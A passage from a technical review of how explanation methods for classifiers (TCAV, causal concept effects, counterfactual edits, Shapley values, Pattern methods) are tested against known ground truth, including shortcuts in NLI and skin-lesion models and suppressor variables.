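The last step is an intervention in which GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if its average probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

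They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. From 625 candidates, they selected ten patterns. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive initial training. Here are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
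|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

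Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not mean that a model uses it. The principle is right, but the row is a weak example because the estimated effect on BERT is about as large as for negation, and the test used only 27 edited pairs. By their own calculation, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. The fourth row is more convincing because the same edits that affected BERT had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

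The edits can also introduce errors. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 checked edits preserved the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If one edit in ten changed the true label and lowered the model's probability by 80 points, the average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut. This estimate is pessimistic because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, but the effects in the table are not much larger. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit for one pattern. Independent support comes from HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading. Training BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy there from 52% to 65%.

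For film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns tested. Because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, they show only that BERT did not depend on those particular words. BERT may still use words like "excellent", so an attribution method could correctly highlight "excellent" in the same review. The edits also test whether the model uses the wording beyond what it contributes to the meaning.

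That distinction is harder to draw for toxic comments. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. UNMASK counts these words as a shortcut, although insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model uses a feature, but people still have to decide whether the model should use it.

Edits can also test patterns that a heat map over words cannot show, such as the relative length of two sentences. However, UNMASK can test only patterns that a language model proposes and a short program can detect. Attribution doesn't require a proposed pattern, so it can highlight a word that nobody thought to test.

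## Can concept explanations tell a concept the model uses from one that only co-occurs with the label?

Heat maps over words or pixels are poorly suited to showing whether a model uses an applicant's gender or a photograph's overall brightness, because such concepts have no single place in the input. Concept explanations score these concepts directly. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV, the best-known method, did more than saliency maps to make warned users reject a bad classifier. But in controlled tests, TCAV has given high scores to concepts that had almost no effect on a model's output.

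### How TCAV scores a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" score, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. At a chosen layer, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which a linear classifier uses to learn to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

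For each photograph x of a zebra, TCAV then computes how fast the zebra score h would change if the network's activity f(x) moved slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x : S(x) > 0\}|}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They discard the concept if its scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

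The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x). If four photographs have values of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and −0.40, the score is 0.75, although the average is negative. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size of the effect. Schrouff and colleagues later combined concept vectors with Integrated Gradients and came closer to the ground truth than ordinary TCAV on synthetic data.

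### Captions that match the label to varying degrees

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. With no noise, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each picture has a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

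The researchers measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it used the image or the caption. All four networks still recognised cabs well, and TCAV gave the image a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate on the uncaptioned pictures, and the TCAV score for the image rose with their accuracy. This is good evidence for TCAV, because the look of a cucumber was equally informative in all four datasets. A method that measured only how strongly the image was associated with the label would have given it the same score for every network.

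However, this check has the same weakness as testing the bird-and-dog network on empty backgrounds. The network might also have used the caption when there was one. Pictures of cabs captioned "cucumber" would have been a stricter test.

The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps of these networks, made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and asked how important the image and the caption were. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

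### The effect of switching only the concept

Suppose most street photographs with bicycles also contain cars, but a bicycle classifier ignores the cars. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, argue that many explanation methods would still name cars as a reason for the answer "bicycle". They propose measuring what happens when someone adds or removes the cars and leaves everything else alone. For a concept C and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

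$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept instead of selecting images that already have it. Leaving out the "do" gives the plain conditional difference, which compares images that happen to have the concept with those that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid C=0]$$

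Goyal and colleagues compared these measures on images of a single red or green bar. Small networks with three layers learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The researchers could repaint each bar without moving it, so they knew the exact effect of colour on the "horizontal" output:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV score |
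|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A network that ignores colour would still show the plain difference in the top row. If there are equally many horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. A network that judges orientation perfectly therefore has an average "horizontal" output of 0.60 for red bars and 0.40 for green bars, a difference of 0.20. Repainting a bar doesn't change its orientation, so the true effect of colour on the output is zero.

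The same calculation for the bottom row gives 0.98. A network that ignored colour would therefore have almost the same plain difference as the actual network, where colour had an effect of 0.58. For an accurate classifier, the plain difference mostly reflects the dataset.

### A TCAV score is not an effect size

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV also overestimates the importance of colour. The bottom row is weak evidence for this, because a TCAV score of 1.00 and an effect of 0.58 can both be correct. The score would be 1.00 if moving towards "red" raised the output by even a tiny amount for every image. The two measures also have different neutral values, 0.5 for a TCAV score and 0 for an effect.

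The disagreement is more serious when a concept has no measurable effect on the network's predictions. In another of the paper's examples, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network gave the same prediction when the researchers changed a bar's colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

Even this could reflect a real influence, because colour might shift the raw score while hardly moving the probability, as with the objects in Yang and Kim's scene networks. The TCAV result would still mislead someone who wants to know whether colour could change the network's answers.

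The concept vector may also be wrong. If the examples of "red" come from the biased dataset, most of them are horizontal, and the linear classifier may learn a mixture of redness and horizontality. Moving the activations along that vector would raise the "horizontal" score even in a network that ignored colour. Using equal numbers of red horizontal and red vertical bars as concept examples would help rule this out.

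In the table, TCAV scores broadly rise with the true effect, but the correlation between colour and orientation mostly does too, so the scores may be tracking the correlation instead. A better test would compare two networks trained on equally biased data but relying on colour to different degrees.

### Bathrooms, showers and generated images

Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and the same kind of pasted object as Yang and Kim, always using one object at the same size and in the same place. Their ResNet-50 networks had to distinguish bathrooms from showers, the two scenes that were easiest to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the networks learned to ignore the object.

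Concepts are harder to add or remove in photographs without a pasted object. The researchers therefore tried to estimate a concept's effect with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. The network also takes the class label and the concept as inputs, so a user can generate the same bathroom with or without the object.

They used it in two ways. Dec-CaCE picks a random code, generates one image with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image, finds its code, and generates a version with the concept switched. It then compares the classifier's output for the real image with its output for the generated one. These are the results for the "bathroom" output:

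| Object in bathrooms | Object in showers | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Dec-CaCE was close to the true effect in every row, as it had been for the coloured bars. EncDec-CaCE was sometimes only half the true effect, and for one set of bars it gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. This may be because it compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaw in the generated image can affect the difference.

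The generator learns from the same biased data as the classifier. If bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car when someone asks only for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks:

- **A concept that must have an effect.** They use the class label itself as the concept. The estimated effect should be large.
- **A concept that cannot have one.** They add a random dummy concept to half of the images. The estimated effect should be close to zero.

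They ran both checks on handwritten digits whose colour was associated with the digit, and measured the average change in probability over the ten possible answers. The maximum is 0.2, because switching from complete certainty in one digit to complete certainty in another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1. The label had an effect of 0.152 and the dummy concept 0.003, so the generator passed.

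Failing either check would suggest that the estimates are substantially wrong, but passing doesn't prove them right, as the researchers acknowledge. A generator that always added cars to bicycles could still pass, because the dummy concept is independent of everything else and the generator has no correlated feature to add by mistake. Dec-CaCE's agreement with the true effects on bars and bathrooms is better evidence for the method, but those images contain one simple concept that is easy to switch.

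### Concept vectors learned without the concept

A concept vector can mix a concept with its usual surroundings in natural photographs too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, investigated this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. Researchers often judge a concept vector by the accuracy of the linear classifier that produced it, called a probe. To show that accuracy can mislead, the team trained probes that had never seen the concept:

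1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Apply it to other pictures without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on new pictures with and without horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the second kind, which the paper calls false-positive concept vectors, was right 74% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

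Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. However, the procedure itself produces some of the overlap between the two probes, because the second learns to detect whatever led the first to output "horse". If the first probe had learned only the shape of a horse and sometimes misclassified cows as horses, the second would learn a similar shape. Its vector would then resemble the first probe's, and it would recognise many real horses without using the pasture.

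A test with new backgrounds is more convincing. The researchers kept the objects but replaced their backgrounds with random images that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%. The most accurate probes on the new backgrounds, which also matched the outline but ignored its position, reached only 61%. Some of the loss may therefore be due to the strange composite images, or to objects that covered as little as 1% of the original picture.

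Maps of the probes' responses showed some of these surroundings. Probes for "car" often responded to the road, and those for "building" to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

If the vector for "horse" also encodes pasture, a high TCAV score could be due to either. Repeating TCAV with new random pictures doesn't solve this, because the horses are still in pastures, so the scores can be consistent across runs and still reflect the wrong concept.

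The vectors were still somewhat useful. Moving towards "dog" raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

### When the correlation reverses

A direct way to tell whether a model uses a concept is to reverse the concept's correlation with the label between the training data and the data used for the explanation. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, for models that take images and text and produce text. Visual concept ranking can test thousands of concepts without hand-labelled examples. A separate model, OpenCLIP, scores how well each image fits each word, and a linear regression finds the direction in the tested model's activity that predicts those scores. The method then averages how fast the log-probability of an answer changes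 in that direction. Unlike a TCAV score, this average includes the size of the change.

The researchers first checked the method on eight pairs of simple visual features, such as red and green objects, or squares and circles. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on 400 images at a time, with five levels of correlation between the features and the label. To find each feature's true effect, they compared the model's outputs for images with and without it in a balanced test set. This simple difference is a fair estimate of the effect because the two features are not associated with each other or with the label in those images.

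Across 800 measurements, the correlation between the method's scores and the true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed on the two that involved position (left/right and top/bottom). For two of the six, the expected concept names did not work, so the researchers replaced them with words the method had ranked highly, such as "loops" and "spots" for "empty" and "filled". An auditor who tested only the obvious words would have missed those features.

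A simpler method, which correlates OpenCLIP's scores with the model's answers and ignores its internal activity, did slightly better on this test. Its weakness appeared when the researchers reversed a correlation:

| | Positive training images | Negative training images | Positive images used for the explanation | Negative images used for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A present | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
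| Feature B present | 10% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

A model that learned from B should treat it as evidence for "negative", even though B is more common on the positive images used for the explanation. Across 60 fine-tuned models, visual concept ranking gave B a negative score 92% of the time, while the simpler method did so 18% of the time. Both methods almost always gave A a positive score.

This is strong evidence that the method's scores depend on what the model learned, not just on what co-occurs in the images being explained. But the 92% is the rate of agreement with the sign the researchers expected, not with a measured effect for each model. Feature A predicted the training labels perfectly, so a model could have ignored B, and then neither sign would be right.

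Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. For OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, two concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin). The images that most strongly activated these concepts showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. To test whether the model relied on the ink, the researchers added purple dots to generated pictures of skin without lesions. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" for darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but for lighter skin only without them. The ranking had predicted this pattern, but the concept names were misleading, so the researchers needed the images and the edit to find out what the model was using.

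### Texts from a known causal model

Changing a concept in a text is hard because one concept can affect others. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) handle this in *LIBERTy* by generating texts from a causal model they wrote. In the three datasets, a classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

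In the nurse dataset, for example, age A and years of experience T each have three levels, numbered from 0 to 2. The program calculates experience as

$$T = \text{round}(0.8A + \varepsilon)$$

where ε is random noise, and any result outside the range becomes 0 or 2. If a nurse is in the youngest group and ε = 0.05, then T = 0, which means four to nine years of experience. GPT-4o writes an interview from these and other values, following a template and some invented personal details.

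To produce the matching counterfactual, the program changes the nurse's age group to the oldest and keeps ε the same. Now 0.8 × 2 + 0.05 = 1.65, so T = 2, or 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o writes the interview again with the same template and personal details, with random sampling switched off. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two interviews is the reference effect of age.

This effect differs slightly from the one Goyal and colleagues defined, because experience has changed along with age. A classifier that used only the nurse's experience would still show an effect of age. That is reasonable for someone asking how older nurses would fare, but it means the benchmark can attribute an effect to a concept the classifier never uses directly.

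Toker and colleagues explained five models: DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5, which they fine-tuned on the generated texts, and Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted. They measured the distance between the explanations and the reference effects, where 0 is perfect, and how often the explanations put two effects in the right order, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
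| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (the better of two versions) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching compares the classifier's output on the original text with its output on existing texts that are similar but have the other value of the concept. The best version measured similarity with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the label. Its error was lowest, at 0.16, when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o, so some of its success may come from the similarity between the two models. Concept erasure, the worst method, removes a concept from the classifier's internal activity and measures the change in its output.

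Language models had written the best counterfactual explanations on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark in which people edited restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models edit texts in similar ways, so CEBaB rewarded imitation of human editing. But LIBERTy puts model-written explanations at a disadvantage. For example, the language model had to guess how much experience should change with age without seeing the equation or data generated from it. A bad guess about the invented causal model doesn't show that the language model misunderstood the classifier.

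The worst method for ranking concepts over a whole dataset combined TCAV's concept vectors with Shapley values. It put 44% of concept pairs in the right order for the nurse interviews, 33% for the disease posts and 45% for the personal statements, while a random order would average 50%. The best of the matching methods reached 86%, 88% and 78%. The TCAV-based method measures how much each concept contributes to a model's predictive performance, which may differ from the effect of changing the concept, so its low scores are not a direct test of ordinary TCAV.

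The counterfactual pairs also show how strongly the classifiers respond to demographic concepts. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible answers, so the maximum is 2. These are the averages for the nurse interviews:

| Concept changed | Effect in the causal model | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
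| Age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were generally less sensitive to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned models. Toker and colleagues attribute this to safety training by the developers, but the table gives that explanation only limited support. Llama-3.1 responded just as weakly to the nurse's department, which is not a demographic concept, and GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than the other four models did. Both models were also prompted without any exposure to the generated training data, so they could not have learned its invented effects. GPT-4o's response to department was about four times its response to age, which fits the safety explanation better, but its response to years of experience was only 0.26.

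## Should an explanation credit a feature that the model uses but that does not predict the label?

A classifier can use a patient's sex even when the disease it detects is equally common in men and women. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose the disease more accurately. Sex is then a suppressor, because the model uses it only to cancel noise in the marker. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of such a model should give sex a high score or none.

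### Two features that share noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The label y is −1 or 1 with even chances, and

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation c. Suppose both have a variance of 1. Predicting the label from x₂ alone is pure guesswork, but x₂ reveals part of the noise in x₁. For data like these, the best classifier is linear, and its weights are the inverse of the noise covariance times the difference between the class means:

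$$w \propto \frac{1}{1-c^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -c \\ -c & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -c \end{pmatrix}$$

If c = 0.8, the model computes x₁ − 0.8x₂ and predicts the label 1 when the result is positive. For example, suppose x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = −1. Based on x₁ alone, the label would seem to be −1. But the value of x₂ suggests that noise has lowered x₁ by about 0.8, and correcting for this gives 0.7, so the model predicts 1.

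The correction reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is

$$\Phi(1/1) \approx 84\% \text{ with } x_1 \text{ alone}, \qquad \Phi(1/0.6) \approx 95\% \text{ with both}$$

A feature that carries no information about the label by itself reduces the error rate by more than two thirds. The suppressor can even have the larger weight. If the noise in x₁ had three times the standard deviation of x₂, the weight on x₂ would be −2.4, so looking only at the top-ranked features would not avoid the problem.

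### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that popular methods give these two features. With c = 0.8 and a weight of 1 on x₁, the formulas give:

| Method | What it measures | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output per unit of the feature | 1 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations between features | Contribution to the output for the input (1, 1) | 1 | −0.8 |
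| Pixel flipping (a removal test) | Rise in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature's values | 3.28 | 1.28 |

LIME, Integrated Gradients and partial dependence plots also give x₂ some importance. So do counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's answer. Here, that change always involves x₂.

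Several methods give x₂ exactly zero, and all of them use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. They include M-plots, which show the model's average output for each value of a feature in the data, and FIRM, which measures how much that average varies. They also include the Pattern method, its extensions PatternNet and PatternAttribution, and a version of Shapley values based on explained variance.

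The Pattern method shows most clearly how this works. It multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, half of it from the label and half from noise:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each result is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. It is zero for x₂ because x₁ tends to be 0.8 higher in examples where x₂ is 1 higher, and their effects on the output cancel out. But raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 0.8. The dispute is about which of these two facts an explanation should report.

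### The case for requiring an association with the label

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues argue that an explanation should credit a feature only if the feature is associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The rule works in one direction only, so an explanation can leave out an informative feature that the model ignores.

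Their main argument is that such explanations can mislead people. If a map explaining a model that predicts a neurological disease highlights a brain region, researchers will probably discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. A doctor who knows that a highlighted feature is unrelated to the disease may instead distrust a good model.

Developers should also treat shortcuts and suppressors differently. A developer who finds a shortcut should usually stop the model from using it, but removing the suppressor x₂ from the example would more than triple the error rate. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues note that feature attribution alone cannot show whether a watermark acts as a suppressor or a shortcut. They add that a method that credits suppressors would be useless to someone who wants to change a real-world outcome.

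The model alone does not show whether x₂ predicts the label. Suppose that in another dataset the noise terms are independent, and the average of x₂ is −0.8 for one class and 0.8 for the other. The best weights are again 1 and −0.8, but now x₂ alone predicts the label with 79% accuracy. A method that uses only the model and its input must give the same explanation for both datasets, although x₂ is pure noise in the original dataset and evidence about the label in the new one.

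### The case for describing the model

Someone who wants to know what the model does needs an explanation that includes x₂. If x₁ = 0.5, the model outputs 1 when x₂ = 0 and −1 when x₂ = 1. In the medical example, a man and a woman with the same marker reading could get different diagnoses, and an explanation that gave sex no importance could not account for the difference. A ground truth based on interventions, like the one in FunnyBirds, would credit the suppressor.

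Leaving x₂ out of the explanation could also hide a weakness in the model. Suppose a new measuring device leaves the same amount of noise in both features but removes the correlation between them. Subtracting 0.8x₂ then adds noise, and accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, worse than using x₁ alone. An auditor who had read that x₂ was unimportant would have no reason to check for this.

Wilming and colleagues reply in *Scrutinizing XAI* that correlated features cannot vary independently, so changing one at a time reveals little about how the model behaves in its intended use. This is a reasonable objection to extreme edits, but men and women often have the same marker reading, so comparing them doesn't require unrealistic inputs.

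The association rule has another problem, with features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with even chances, and the label is their product. Neither feature predicts the label alone, so the rule forbids crediting either, although together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. (Their version uses the values 0 and 1, for which each feature does predict the label on its own.)

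Wilming and colleagues accept that studying a model's responses can be useful for debugging, but they suggest crediting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. Reporting influence and association separately would be more useful, because a feature with a strong influence and no association is probably a suppressor or part of a combination, and a user might want to know about either. Testing the association is easy for a feature like sex but harder for a pixel, whose meaning changes from image to image.

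### True to the model or true to the data?

A similar dispute about Shapley values concerns features that are associated with the label but that the model does not use. Interventional Shapley values, which Janzing and colleagues recommended, always give an unused feature zero. Conditional Shapley values, which infer unknown features from the known ones, may give it a nonzero value. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the application.

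Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person would die within five years. The interventional version gave body mass index (BMI) no importance, because the model did not use it. The conditional version gave it some, because BMI is correlated with features such as waist size. They point out that the conditional version could help reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

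They then tested each version on a task meant to suit it:

- **Loans.** A logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers set each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.
- **Genes.** The researchers took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes.

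The loan result follows almost directly from the mathematics. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The gene result is more informative, but it depends partly on the Lasso. When Chen and colleagues used an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, the interventional ranking also improved.

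Others have defended the conditional version more broadly. Sarpong and Commey cite an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that the interventional version tests the model on implausible inputs and can produce excessively large scores for highly correlated features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, and splits them into a feature's direct effect and its effect through correlated features. It still recommends the interventional version in court and the conditional one in hospitals. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), conditional values require users to estimate how the features depend on each other, which is difficult.

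Being "true to the data" in this sense does not satisfy the association rule. Once x₁ is known, learning x₂ changes the expected output, so conditional Shapley values credit the suppressor too:

| Feature | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with the label but unused (BMI) | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Used but independent of the label (x₂) | Credit | Credit | No credit |

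Only the interventional column shows what the model responds to. The Pattern method would be a poor way to find out whether a model uses BMI, even if it handles suppressors well.

### A linear benchmark with a known suppressor

*Scrutinizing XAI*, first released in 2021, tested many explanation methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. A signal that depends on the label appears in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label appears in the upper left and upper right. A classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. The ground truth contains only the signal's pixels, so any importance assigned to the right half counts as a false positive.

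The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They measured how well the importance scores separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 at the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were also almost perfect. Permutation importance and LRP gave the lower left corner, which contains only signal, much less importance than the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor.

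This is good evidence that many methods credit suppressors, but weak evidence that Pattern explains models better. In linear data, Pattern estimates the same signal that defines the ground truth. A tester could find the same pixels without any model by correlating each pixel with the label. PatternNet's maps for individual images also looked like its average map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

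### XAI-TRIS: suppressors in the background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Each of their datasets contains 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **LIN:** there is either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **MULT:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
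- **RIGID:** a T or an L appears anywhere, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes are always present, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The label depends on whether the two signs match.

The backgrounds are white noise, smoothed noise or grey photographs from ImageNet. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries some information about the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor. The ground truth contains only the pixels of the shapes and, in LIN and MULT, those of the empty position, because the absence of a shape there is also evidence.

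The researchers compared sixteen attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random scores and the image itself. They applied the methods to a linear model, a network with four fully connected layers and a convolutional network. They measured the share of importance on the correct pixels and the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much importance would have to move, and how far, to match the correct pixels.

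No method was best overall. Most did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, especially in the RIGID task. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the sixteen methods in the RIGID and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in LIN and were the best in XOR, where the shapes never move, but did worse in RIGID. Explanation quality also differed between networks with similar accuracy. In RIGID with smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's explanations were much better.

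Suppressors may not explain the whole difference between the backgrounds. The researchers adjusted the strength of the shapes to make each task solvable, and in RIGID their relative strength was 0.575 on white noise but 0.375 on smoothed noise. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) later kept the strength fixed in an XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. All the existing methods still got worse, which supports the suppressor explanation.

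Neither study measured how much the networks responded to the background. Crediting a background pixel is an error under both views if changing the pixel does not alter the output, but only under the association rule if it does. The benchmark counts both cases as errors.

XOR also shows that the association rule is too strict a definition of the ground truth. Each shape is added and subtracted equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Under this rule, an explanation would be wrong to credit any pixel. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are related to the label "by construction", which makes the ground truth depend on how the data were generated.

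*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether whitening the data, which removes correlations between features, before training helps. In the two-feature example, a common form of whitening reduces the weight on x₂ from 80% to 37% of the weight on x₁. But it does this by mixing the features, so the new x₂ contains some of x₁ and is no longer independent of the label.

### PatternLocal

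Gjølbye and colleagues adapted the Pattern method to models that are not linear. Their method, PatternLocal, has three steps:

1. Use LIME or a similar method to find weights w that approximate the model near the input.
2. Apply these weights to the training examples, giving more influence to examples close to the input. This produces an approximate output ỹ for each one.
3. Score each feature by its covariance with ỹ among those examples, divided by the variance of ỹ plus a small constant λ that stabilises the result:

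$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

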